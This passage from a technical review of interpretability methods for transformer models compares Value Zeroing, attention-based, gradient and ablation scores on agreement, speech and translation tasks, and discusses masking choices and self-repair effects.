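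Value Zeroing leaves queries and keys unchanged because changing a token's whole input vector would also change the attention pattern. Setting the input vector to zero wouldn't remove the token either, because BERT's keys and values have bias terms, $k_j = x_j W_K + b_K$ and $v_j = x_j W_V + b_V$. A token with a zero vector therefore still has the key $b_K$ and the value $b_V$. It still receives attention, possibly more than before, and the weights on the other tokens change to compensate.

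Because Value Zeroing leaves queries and keys unchanged, it measures only what a token supplies given where the heads attend. Suppose the blank picks up information from "pictures" in layer 3, and this information then determines which word the blank attends to in layer 8. In layer 8, Value Zeroing credits that word but not "pictures".

Dividing by the total in step 5 also removes information about how much mixing a layer does, leaving only each token's share of it. If the cue word moves the blank's vector by 0.10 in one layer, and all the other tokens together also move it by 0.10, the cue's share is 50%. It is still 50% in a layer where both amounts are 0.001.

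The choice of distance mattered little. The researchers tried Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance as well, and found the same pattern. For Euclidean distance, BERT's design probably explains this. Every layer ends with a normalisation that gives all vectors roughly the same length $r$, and for two vectors of equal length

$$\|a - b\|^2 = 2r^2\,(1 - \cos(a, b))$$

so both distances put the tokens in the same order. In models that normalise before attention, the vectors leaving a layer can differ in length, and the two distances can disagree.

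### Sentences with a known cue

The test sentences come from five BLiMP datasets that cover three kinds of number agreement. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible.

| Agreement between | Example | Right word | Wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and reflexive pronoun | Many teenagers were helping ___. | themselves | herself |
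| Determiner and noun | Sara noticed ___ white hospitals. | these | this |
| Subject and verb | Kristen ___ fixed this chair. | has | have |

This gave 4,276 sentences, in which a parser located the cue words. The researchers used half of the sentences to fine-tune BERT to choose between the two candidate words, which raised its accuracy from 96% to 99%. They tested BERT on the other 2,138 both before and after fine-tuning. Of the three tests, they ran only the cue-alignment test on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, whose designs are similar to BERT's.

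The paper describes the cue as the only word that determines the answer. That is true for "Kristen" and "hospitals" but slightly overstated for the first example, where "many", "teenagers" and "were" all show that the subject is plural. BERT could predict "themselves" correctly by relying on "were", and the evaluation could then penalize a score that accurately credited "were".

### Cue alignment

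The simplest test is how much of the score at the blank goes to the cue. The researchers measured this as the cue's share of the total score and as average precision, which depends only on how the tokens rank. With a single cue token, average precision is one divided by the cue's rank, so it is 1 for first place and ½ for second.

In every layer of BERT, Value Zeroing assigned more importance to the cue than any other context-mixing score did, and the results for RoBERTa and ELECTRA were similar. Norm-weighted attention did much better than raw attention, which always scored below random numbers. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift favoured the cue only in the early layers.

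"Below random" sounds damning for raw attention, but attention sinks could produce it on their own. "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne." has 11 tokens, counting the blank, the full stop and BERT's two special symbols. Random scores give the cue an average precision of

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{11}\right) \approx 0.27$$

If the two special symbols and the full stop take the first three places, the cue can rank no higher than fourth, which gives an average precision of at most 0.25. Raw attention could therefore rank "pictures" above every other word and still score below random numbers. The paper doesn't run the test without these symbols, so it's unclear how often the cue receives the most attention among the actual words. The result does show that raw attention is misleading if used without adjustment.

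The comparison between Value Zeroing and extended norm-weighted attention is harder to interpret than *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* suggests. Extending norm-weighted attention to include the residual connection and the first normalisation made the cue seem almost irrelevant. The paper attributes the cue's recovery under Value Zeroing to that method also covering the feed-forward network. But the two methods also treat the residual vector differently. The extended norm score counts it as the blank's contribution to itself, whereas Value Zeroing leaves it in place in both the original and the altered layer, so it isn't attributed to any token.

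That difference alone could explain a lot. If the residual vector has length 0.90, the cue's contribution 0.05, and the other contributions add up to 0.05, the cue gets 5% of the total with the residual vector included and half without it. Measuring the cosine distance before the feed-forward network would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the researchers don't report this measurement.

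### Correlation with probing

Cue alignment is based on the assumption that a good score should favour the cue, but this assumption doesn't specify in which layers. To find out where BERT uses the cue, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, for each layer to predict from the blank's vector whether the answer is singular or plural. They expected the probe to do better in layers where the blank's vector depends more on the cue.

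They measured the probe's success by compression, which for two classes is the number of labels divided by the number of bits needed to transmit them using the probe. Guessing gives a compression of 1, and a compression of 2 means each label takes half a bit on average. They computed the Spearman correlation across layers between compression and the cue's share of each score.

| Score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
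|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| DeepLift | −0.97 | −1.00 |

The researchers conclude that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. They also observe that compression rises monotonically with depth. If so, ranking the layers by compression puts them in order from 1 to 12, and each correlation in the table is a correlation with depth. DeepLift's −1.00 means the cue's share fell at every step up the network, and Value Zeroing's 0.65 means it mostly rose.

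#### Why the gradient scores had to fall

The gradients in this test measure how context tokens affect the prediction, which BERT computes from the blank's final vector alone. After the last layer, a context token can't affect the prediction, so its gradient is exactly zero. In the layers just below, it can affect the prediction only through the few layers that remain.

A made-up model with 12 layers shows the result. Each layer adds a tenth of the cue's vector $c$ to the blank's vector $m$, and the cue's vector itself never changes:

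$$m_{\ell+1} = m_\ell + 0.1\,c$$

The prediction is $f = m_{13} \cdot w$, where $m_{13}$ is the blank's vector after the last layer. Let $c \cdot w = 1$, and let the blank start with $m_1 \cdot w = 0$. For the vectors entering layer $\ell$, gradient times input is then $0.1\,(13 - \ell)$ for the cue and $0.1\,(\ell - 1)$ for the blank.

| Entering layer | Score of the cue | Score of the blank | Cue's share |
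|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 8% |

The cue's share of the gradient score has a correlation of −1 with depth, even though all 12 layers do the same thing. Value Zeroing would give the cue 100% in every layer, because no other token supplies anything. Both results are correct, because the gradient score measures the part of the cue's effect that has yet to reach the blank, while Value Zeroing measures what happens in one layer.

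The drop in the gradient score from one layer to the next would be fairer to compare with a one-layer score. In the made-up model this drop is 0.1 everywhere, exactly the amount each layer mixes in. In BERT it would be only a rough guide, because information about the cue also moves to other context tokens before it reaches the blank. One could also differentiate the blank's vector after one layer with respect to the vectors entering that layer. Pascual and colleagues did something close to this for single heads, and the result followed raw attention closely, so it might also do badly on cue alignment. That would still be a fairer test of gradients, because both scores would cover a single layer.

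#### What the probe supports

The probe is an imperfect match for Value Zeroing too, because it reads everything the blank has accumulated so far, while Value Zeroing measures what one layer adds. If BERT added the subject's number to the blank in layer 4 and kept it there, a correct one-layer score would peak in layer 4 and then drop, while the probe would stay accurate. The correlation between them would be low or even negative.

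Increases in compression are more relevant. In the fine-tuned model, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and Value Zeroing scored the cue higher in those two layers. This supports the method, though two layers are not many and the paper doesn't report a correlation between the scores and the increases.

The lead over norm-weighted attention is also uncertain. With 12 layers, the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.30, so gaps of 0.13 and 0.08 between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

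### Correlation with blank-out

The remaining test covers the whole model, which largely removes the mismatch between one layer and many. The researchers scored each token by blank-out, using the unknown-word symbol as the placeholder. The output they measured was the probability of the right word out of the two candidates. For the gradient methods, they used the scores of the input vectors, since those gradients pass through every layer. They combined the other scores across layers with rollout. The table gives the Spearman correlations with blank-out.

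| Score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with the residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| The same, with the residual and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.07 | 0.21 |
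| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing comes first in both columns. This is all the more impressive because the gradient methods are computed for the specific word being predicted, and Value Zeroing doesn't use the prediction at all. It measures only how much vectors change direction.

However, the lead over DeepLift is only 0.06 before fine-tuning and 0.02 after. The paper gives no margins of error. If the figures are averages over 2,138 sentences, sampling error is around 0.01, so the 0.06 gap is probably real but the 0.02 gap may not be. Correlations of 0.29 and 0.31 both roughly mean that the score and blank-out rank about 60% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

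#### How bad is a correlation of 0.3?

All the correlations are low, but this may be due more to the test than to the scores. In an agreement sentence, one word has a large effect and the others have almost none. For "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus", blanking out "pictures" lowered the fine-tuned model's probability of "were" by 0.99. Blank-out still ranks the remaining tokens, based on differences between tiny effects.

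Suppose a score always puts the cue first, as blank-out does, and orders the other $n - 1$ tokens at random. Its expected Spearman correlation with blank-out is

$$1 - \frac{n-2}{n+1} = \frac{3}{n+1}$$

For a sentence with 11 tokens, this is 0.25, and for one with 8 tokens it is 0.33. So a score that always ranks the cue first but orders the other tokens at random would do about as well as Value Zeroing did. A score could also reach 0.26 by ranking the small words roughly right while often missing the cue. Counting how often each whole-model score ranked the cue first would distinguish these cases, but the paper reports cue alignment only layer by layer.

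#### The problem of sign

In the same example, the gradient methods highlighted "hat", which the paper calls surprising. "Hat" is an attractor, so blanking it out should make "were" more likely, which gives it a negative blank-out score and puts it at the bottom of the ranking.

The researchers made all the other scores positive before comparing them. If they did this by taking absolute values, a gradient method that correctly identified "hat" as a strong influence against "were" would rank it near the top and be scored lower for it. One such word can lower a rank correlation a lot, as CLS did for rollout in the verb-number experiment.

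Value Zeroing scores are also unsigned, but in this sentence "pictures" received most of the total score. Measuring only the size of each blank-out effect, as Jain and Wallace did for their leave-one-out scores, would have been fairer to the unsigned scores and might have changed the ranking of the methods.

#### An ablation as the judge

Blank-out and Value Zeroing are both ablations, which may favour Value Zeroing. Blank-out also changes the attention pattern in every layer, which the researchers had objected to as a way of studying mixing. Their use of it here is consistent with that objection, because they use it to explain the final decision rather than the mixing in one layer. But part of any disagreement between blank-out and Value Zeroing must come from this change in attention, so even a perfect measure of mixing would not reach a correlation of 1 with blank-out.

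The similarity between the methods alone does not explain the result, though, because ALTI also measures the effect of removing a contribution and it did worse than DeepLift.

Comparing this with Abnar and Zuidema's experiment suggests that the model matters at least as much as the method. On a similar task with the same placeholder, attention rollout scored 0.71 in their small model but −0.10 in BERT. Their model had learned only to predict verb number, whereas BERT directs a lot of attention to separators and punctuation, which rollout counts as content.

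GlobEnc agreed closely with gradients in BERT classifiers, but its correlation with blank-out here is close to zero. The tasks and the trained models differ between the two comparisons.

### French homophones in speech models

The same four researchers next applied the method to speech. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses French words that sound the same but are spelled differently, such as "livre" (book) and "livres" (books). To transcribe "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") correctly, a system has to use the cue "les", which sounds different from the singular "le".

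They collected 1,000 recordings in which all five models transcribed both the cue and the target correctly. Three of the models were versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that produces the text. The other two, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, have only an encoder.

A spoken word covers about 19 of the encoder's input vectors, so the researchers set all of a word's value vectors to zero at once and averaged the effect over the target word's vectors. They compared the results with raw attention and norm-weighted attention. They chose Value Zeroing and norm-weighted attention as the best available methods. They included no gradient scores, so the study doesn't show whether gradients would have agreed.

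Value Zeroing and norm-weighted attention largely agreed. In XLSR-53, both scored the cue highest in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. In Whisper, both indicated little use of the cue in the encoder and a lot in the decoder, where Value Zeroing scored it somewhat higher. Raw attention was nearly uniform and showed little of this pattern. The cue's share stayed low in copies of the models with random weights, so the pattern must come from training.

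Norm-weighted attention leaves out the feed-forward network, yet it gave nearly the same results as Value Zeroing, which includes it. At least in these models, one can apparently find the cue without accounting for that network.

Probing also provides better evidence here than it did in BERT. In the XLSR models, a classifier's accuracy at reading singular or plural from the target word had a clear spike around layer 10. Because accuracy doesn't simply rise with depth, a match with Value Zeroing is more informative. (In Whisper's decoder the probe was useless, because even with random weights it could recognise the written word and infer its number.)

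Finally, Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the cue in the recording. This greatly reduced the XLSR models' confidence in the right spelling but hardly affected Whisper's. Whisper's confidence did fall when they replaced "les" in the text it had already generated. Silencing the sound as well gave a similar drop, so the decoder seems to rely on its own text for agreement, as Value Zeroing had indicated. This test is coarser than ranking every word, but it checks a specific claim about where in the model the cue takes effect. The researchers note that each target has a single cue, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where several words help or conflict.

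### Tests from 2026

Two studies from 2026 included Value Zeroing in broader comparisons, with mixed results.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether attribution scores help another model translate. They used eight methods to score how much each source word mattered for each translated word in a trained "teacher" model. They then fed these scores into the attention of a new "student" model and measured its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

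With Marian-MT as the teacher, attention, Value Zeroing, and gradient times input taken at the encoder's last layer helped the student most. With mBART, a larger multilingual teacher, Value Zeroing was best for all three language pairs. From French to English, the best student with Value Zeroing scores reached 63.0, compared with 59.7 for attention and about 27 without help.

Gains that large call for caution because the scores leaked information about the answer. The teacher computed them using the reference translation, and the student received them during testing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the results only to compare the methods. Even so, the test may favour scores that resemble attention, since the student has to use them in its own attention. In a follow-up experiment, a new Transformer learned to produce attention scores more easily than any other kind, and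 scores that were easier to produce also helped the student more.

The most interesting result for the comparison with BERT is that gradient times input scores from the encoder's last layer helped much more than scores from its input, even though the formula was the same. Gradients can thus perform well or poorly depending on which part of the network they cover, as in the probing test, though here the later layer did better.

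Value Zeroing did less well in decoder-only language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared it with attention, four gradient methods and random scores, among others, in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan set input vectors to zero at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores, and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities. In an older version of this test, methods with higher average scores kept more words. On film reviews, Value Zeroing kept 8 words on average, compared with 80 for random scores. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected fraction of words.

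On sufficiency, every method beat random scores in both models, including Value Zeroing (0.495 against 0.427, and 0.463 against 0.365). On comprehensiveness, Value Zeroing was slightly better than random in one model (0.516 against 0.499) and slightly worse in the other (0.766 against 0.779).

Value Zeroing scored below random mainly because of one dataset of yes/no questions, where the numbers are much larger than elsewhere and so dominate the average. On the other four datasets, Value Zeroing averaged 0.57 in that model, compared with 0.50 for random scores. It was the best method in both models on biography generation, but the worst in one of them on single-sentence sentiment.

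The main test also recomputes attention after each removal, which Value Zeroing deliberately avoids. Huang and Chan call this dynamic routing, as opposed to fixed routing, where the model keeps the attention weights from the original text. Fixed routing is closer to Value Zeroing because both remove a word's content without changing the attention pattern. Blank-out in BERT is dynamic by this definition, so the correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 came from the type of test less favourable to Value Zeroing.

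## Several cues at once, and the choice of what to remove

The agreement sentences in the last section mostly have a single cue word, but ordinary text often gives the same information twice. If we remove "great" from "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a sentiment classifier can stay just as confident because "liked" is enough on its own, and the same is true if we remove "liked" instead. Leave-one-out then scores both words near zero, even though the prediction depends on them.

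### Two words, alone and together

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. If either word is enough on its own, the output is an OR. If the model needs both, as with "not" and "bad" in "not bad", it is an AND:

$$f_{\text{OR}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2, \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = x_1x_2$$

Both functions give 1 with both words present and 0 with neither. With one word, OR stays at 1 and AND drops to 0. The two words in each pair get equal scores:

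| Score of each word, both present | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value averages each word's credit over both orders in which the two words can be added. The word added first gets all the credit in the OR, and the word added last gets all of it in the AND, so each word gets ½ in both cases.

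Removing both words changes the output by 1 in each function, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 for the OR and 2 for the AND. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value get the total right. However, they give the two functions identical scores, so they can't show whether the words duplicate each other or depend on each other. The interaction term can:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

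The interaction between the two words is −1 for the OR and +1 for the AND. Computing it requires a run with both words removed, so covering every pair in a text of 50 tokens takes 1,225 such runs.

Gradient times input matches leave-one-out in the table because both formulas are linear in each word separately, but a trained network may not be. For example, the function $1/(1 + e^{-20(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)})$ is almost exactly an AND when each word is fully present or fully absent. Leave-one-out gives each word 0.9999, but gradient times input gives each only 0.0009 because the output is saturated when both words are present.

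Redundancy also distorts rankings. If removing "really" from the film review shifts the probability by 0.02, leave-one-out ranks "really" above both "great" and "liked". A method that ranks those two words highest would then get a lower score for agreement with leave-one-out.

Value Zeroing is less affected by this problem because it measures the change in a vector rather than in a decision. Two tokens with equal attention weights and identical value vectors both get credit, as in the attention head worked by hand.

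### Biographies with several gender cues

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used Value Zeroing on Wikipedia biographies with two to six gender cues. One has the cues "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He", and the model has to predict a later "his". The test set had 1,435 biographies, 287 for each number of cues, and the researchers analysed only those where the model chose the right pronoun. They compared BERT with GPT-2, which sees only the words before the blank.

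They also patched value vectors. They reversed every cue in each text ("Amy Willinsky" for "Ron Masak", "actress" for "actor") and ran the model on the result. Then they ran the original text again, replacing one token's value vector in one layer with the one from the reversed text, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun dropped. Like Value Zeroing, this leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged.

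Reversing a cue is a more sensitive test than removing it when other cues remain. If three cues each add 2 to the logit of "his" relative to "her", "his" has a probability of 0.998. Removing one cue lowers the probability to 0.982, while reversing that cue, so that it subtracts 2, lowers the probability to 0.881.

According to both interventions, BERT relied mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. With Value Zeroing, BERT's preference appeared from the middle layers onward, while GPT-2's began in the early layers and peaked near the top, with the first cue contributing least. Fine-tuning on the task strengthened both patterns. To check that BERT wasn't just favouring first names, the researchers dropped the surname and replaced the first name with "he" or "she". Both models kept their preferences.

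The one exception was GPT-2 with only two cues, where patching the first cue lowered the probability more than patching the second. The two cues there are usually the first name and the surname, and a surname such as "Masak" indicates little about gender.

Norm-weighted attention, which includes the value vectors, gave results consistent with the Value Zeroing ablation in BERT. The researchers had no implementation of it for GPT-2. Raw attention and attention rollout, which leave out the value vectors, showed no clear pattern in either model. The study reports no gradient score, so it doesn't show whether gradients would pick the same cue.

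The agreement between the two interventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because both act on a position in one layer rather than on a word in the text. In GPT-2, a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. By layer 8, the vector at "He" may already contain information from "Ron", and the patched vector comes from a text in which the gender of "Ron" is reversed too. The last cue may therefore seem most influential partly because gender information from earlier cues has collected at its position. Reversing one cue at a time in the text would separate the effect of the last cue from the effect of that collected information.

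Information can move between positions within a few layers. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted some of the numbers in arithmetic sequences and then restored the clean activation at individual positions of a 10-layer model. In the lowest layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an uncorrupted one. By layers 3 to 4, restoring an uncorrupted position had the larger effect.

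### Perturbed Masking

Perturbed Masking avoids this difficulty by changing the input and following the effect through the whole model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, developed it to find out which words in a sentence BERT treats as related. It works in two steps:

1. Replace the target word $i$ with BERT's mask symbol and record the final vector at that position.
2. Replace a context word $j$ with the mask symbol as well, and record the target's final vector again.

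The score is the distance between the two vectors. If $H(x \setminus \{i\})_i$ is the vector at position $i$ with word $i$ masked, then

$$f(i,j) = d\left(H(x \setminus \{i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{i,j\})_i\right)$$

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of $d$, the Euclidean distance between the vectors and the drop in the probability of the original word. Repeating the procedure for every pair gives a table of scores for the sentence. Each run with two masks is used to score both words' effects on each other, so a 20-word sentence takes 210 runs (20 with one mask and 190 with two).

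In a sentence containing "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", masking "media" changed the vector for "transitions" far more than masking "on" did, although both words are next to it. This fits the grammar, since "media transitions" is a phrase and "transitions on" is not.

To test this more broadly, Wu and colleagues used each table of scores to build a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. The percentages below are the share of words linked to the right head.

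| Method | Sentences of up to 10 words | Sentences of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed Masking, Euclidean distance | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Perturbed Masking, probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Always choose the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights, Euclidean distance | 16.9 | 10.2 |

Training clearly matters, but the lead over the next-word rule is modest. Some errors are only differences of convention. In "on Sunday", for example, Perturbed Masking chose "on" as the head, while the reference tree has "Sunday". When the researchers ignored link direction, the lead on the longer sentences grew from 6.7 to 12.2 percentage points.

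The two distances come from the same ablation, yet only the vector distance beats the next-word rule on the longer sentences. A likely reason is that the vector contains grammatical information that has little effect on the probability of any one word. The test is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the trees come from linguists rather than from BERT.

Perturbed Masking and Value Zeroing both score how much a vector changes, but they can give quite different results. Unlike Value Zeroing, Perturbed Masking changes queries, keys and values in every layer, so its score includes indirect effects through other words. It also has to mask the target word, so it can't show how context changes the vector of an unmasked word, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers.

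It doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. If "actor" and "He" both identify the missing pronoun, masking only one may barely change the pronoun's vector. Measuring their interaction would require masking both along with the pronoun.

### What fills the gap

Perturbed Masking uses BERT's mask symbol, whereas the blank-out experiments described above used the unknown-word symbol. Other researchers delete the word or set its vector to zero. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five such choices in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

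They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens for each choice and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the missing tokens were the same, they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model.

Attention masking and the mask symbol did best. Their largest lead over the third-best choice ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on the same task. The remaining choice, averaging the prediction over likely substitute words, was often more than 10 points worse than the best.

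That last result may have less to do with unfamiliarity. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "great" or "terrible", the sentence is ordinary but may have the opposite meaning, so accuracy measures familiarity only if the replacement is neutral.

The comparison doesn't include the unknown-word symbol. BERT's training replaced about 12% of tokens with the mask symbol, so BERT has at least learned to treat that symbol as a missing word. The unknown-word symbol probably appeared much less often in training, since BERT splits rare words into pieces.

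#### Why unfamiliar inputs distort scores

Hase and colleagues argue that when a word is replaced in the input to a single trained model, the replacement must have caused any drop in the output, because nothing else changed. They therefore reject the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs, that the drop might come from the strange input and not from the missing word. They object instead that with unfamiliar inputs, the size of the drop depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect, such as the random seed.

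They illustrate this with a classifier that rates single words as positive or negative and never saw the mask symbol while training on this task. A word's leave-one-out score is the classifier's output for the word minus its output for the mask symbol. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained with different seeds, both give "good" a positive probability of 0.95. If one gives the mask symbol 0.90 and the other gives it 0.10, "good" scores 0.05 in the first copy and 0.85 in the second, even if both copies give the same output for every real word.

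#### Zeros, averages and swaps

Inside the network, researchers usually replace an activation with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value from another text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three on one scale. They take a true statement and a false one that differ in a single detail, and record a component's activation on each, $a$ and $a'$. Replacing the activation with $v$ then amounts to a dose of

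$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 reverses it. If $a = 5$ and $a' = 3$, the usual choices give these doses:

| Replacement | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Average over many texts (say 4.5) | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
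| Value from the other statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

In this case, replacing the activation with the average removes too little, and replacing it with zero goes far past a full reversal. If the two activations were 1 and −1, zero would be exactly the midpoint. Setting an activation to zero can therefore test something different for each component and each text.

The same applies to tokens. Setting the value vector of "actor" to zero removes everything the word supplies, whereas replacing it with the vector from "actress" mainly changes the gender. A word can therefore score high under Value Zeroing and low under value patching, with both scores correct.

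### Training the model on masked text

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, one remedy is to train the model on them. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with most of its words removed and the correct label kept. This lowered average accuracy over six datasets by only 0.7 percentage points, but it improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements.

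Training on incomplete texts also changed the comparison between explanation methods. On SNLI, ordinary BERT models had an average sufficiency score (lower is better) of 20.0 with LIME and 43.8 with Integrated Gradients. For models trained on incomplete texts, the scores were 27.1 and 32.9, so LIME's lead fell from 23.8 points to 5.8.

A random search over sets of words also suggests that the ordinary models' scores were unreliable. The best sets it found for these models had an average sufficiency of −1.5, meaning that the models were on average slightly more confident with a few words than with the whole text. After the extra training, the average was 15.4. Hase and colleagues explain that when inputs are unfamiliar, a search can more easily find a set of words that happens to push the model's confidence to an extreme.

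Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, applied a similar method to RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They masked a random share of tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. Performance on complete texts did not fall. When every token was masked, the models trained this way did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinary models did worse. A statistical test on the models' internal vectors consistently classed masked texts as in-distribution only for the models trained on masked text.

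They then masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, a few at a time, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random tokens. After each step they recomputed the scores on the masked text. This partly solves the OR problem, because once "great" is gone, leave-one-out gives "liked" its full score. The table shows the area between the two performance curves, in percent, for RoBERTa-base. Higher is better, and a negative number means worse than random. bAbI-2 is a dataset of artificial question-answering texts.

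| Score | SST-2, signed | SST-2, unsigned | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Gradient saliency | not applicable | 12.2 | not applicable | 28.5 |

On SST-2, keeping a score's sign matters more than choosing between leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients. Masking by signed score removes the words that support the prediction and keeps the words against it, so it can flip the predicted label. Without signs, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and saliency are within 4.4 points of one another. But signs help only when they are correct, and signed gradient times input did worse than random. On bAbI-2, Integrated Gradients matched leave-one-out.

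The researchers also searched directly for the masking order that lowers performance most. The search reached 56.4 on SST-2 and 41.1 on bAbI-2, so leave-one-out recomputed at each step came close to these scores.

This test also relies on masking, which favours leave-one-out. Madsen and colleagues can't say how much their training improved the scores, because they consider the test invalid in ordinary models. The training also produces a new model, so it is of little help in explaining one already in use.

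### Later layers that compensate

Even with a familiar replacement, a small ablation score doesn't prove that a part of the model contributed little. Later layers receive different inputs after the ablation, and their outputs sometimes make up for what is missing.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. They compared the total change in the leading word's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is what its output alone adds to that logit. For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation may also disrupt later layers.

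In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading word's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would reduce it by only about 0.3. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't be the cause because the model was trained without it.

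Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from one token to the next, and for some tokens removing the head even improved the prediction.

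Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the contributions of everything else. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

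Here too, the result depends on what replaces the activations. For one head in a small Pythia model, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens examined when the replacement activations came from another text, on 99% when they were averages, and on 100% when they were zeros. Replacing another head's activations with zeros sometimes raised the right word's logit, even though that head had been supporting the word. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against using zeros.

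#### What compensation does to gradients

Compensation can make gradients and ablation disagree, depending on its form. Suppose a component adds $x$ to the logit and a later one always subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the first component lowers the logit by $0.3x$. The logit's slope with respect to $x$ is 0.3, so gradient times input also gives $0.3x$. Now suppose the later component does nothing until $x$ falls below half its normal value, then supplies the full missing amount. The slope at the normal value is 1, so gradient times input gives $x$, while ablation gives 0.

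Ahmad and colleagues find mostly the steady kind. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they varied the dose on one or two neurons that carry much of a true-or-false judgment. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably, 52 against the signal and 16 with it. A straight line fitted to three doses predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. On this account, the opposition is already present before ablation, and ablation only releases it.

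This supports the use of gradients, within limits. The researchers chose the components for their visible links to words about truth and falsity, not at random. The linear relationship also holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond a full reversal the response levels off, so an ablation like the zero in the table above could still disagree with the gradient.

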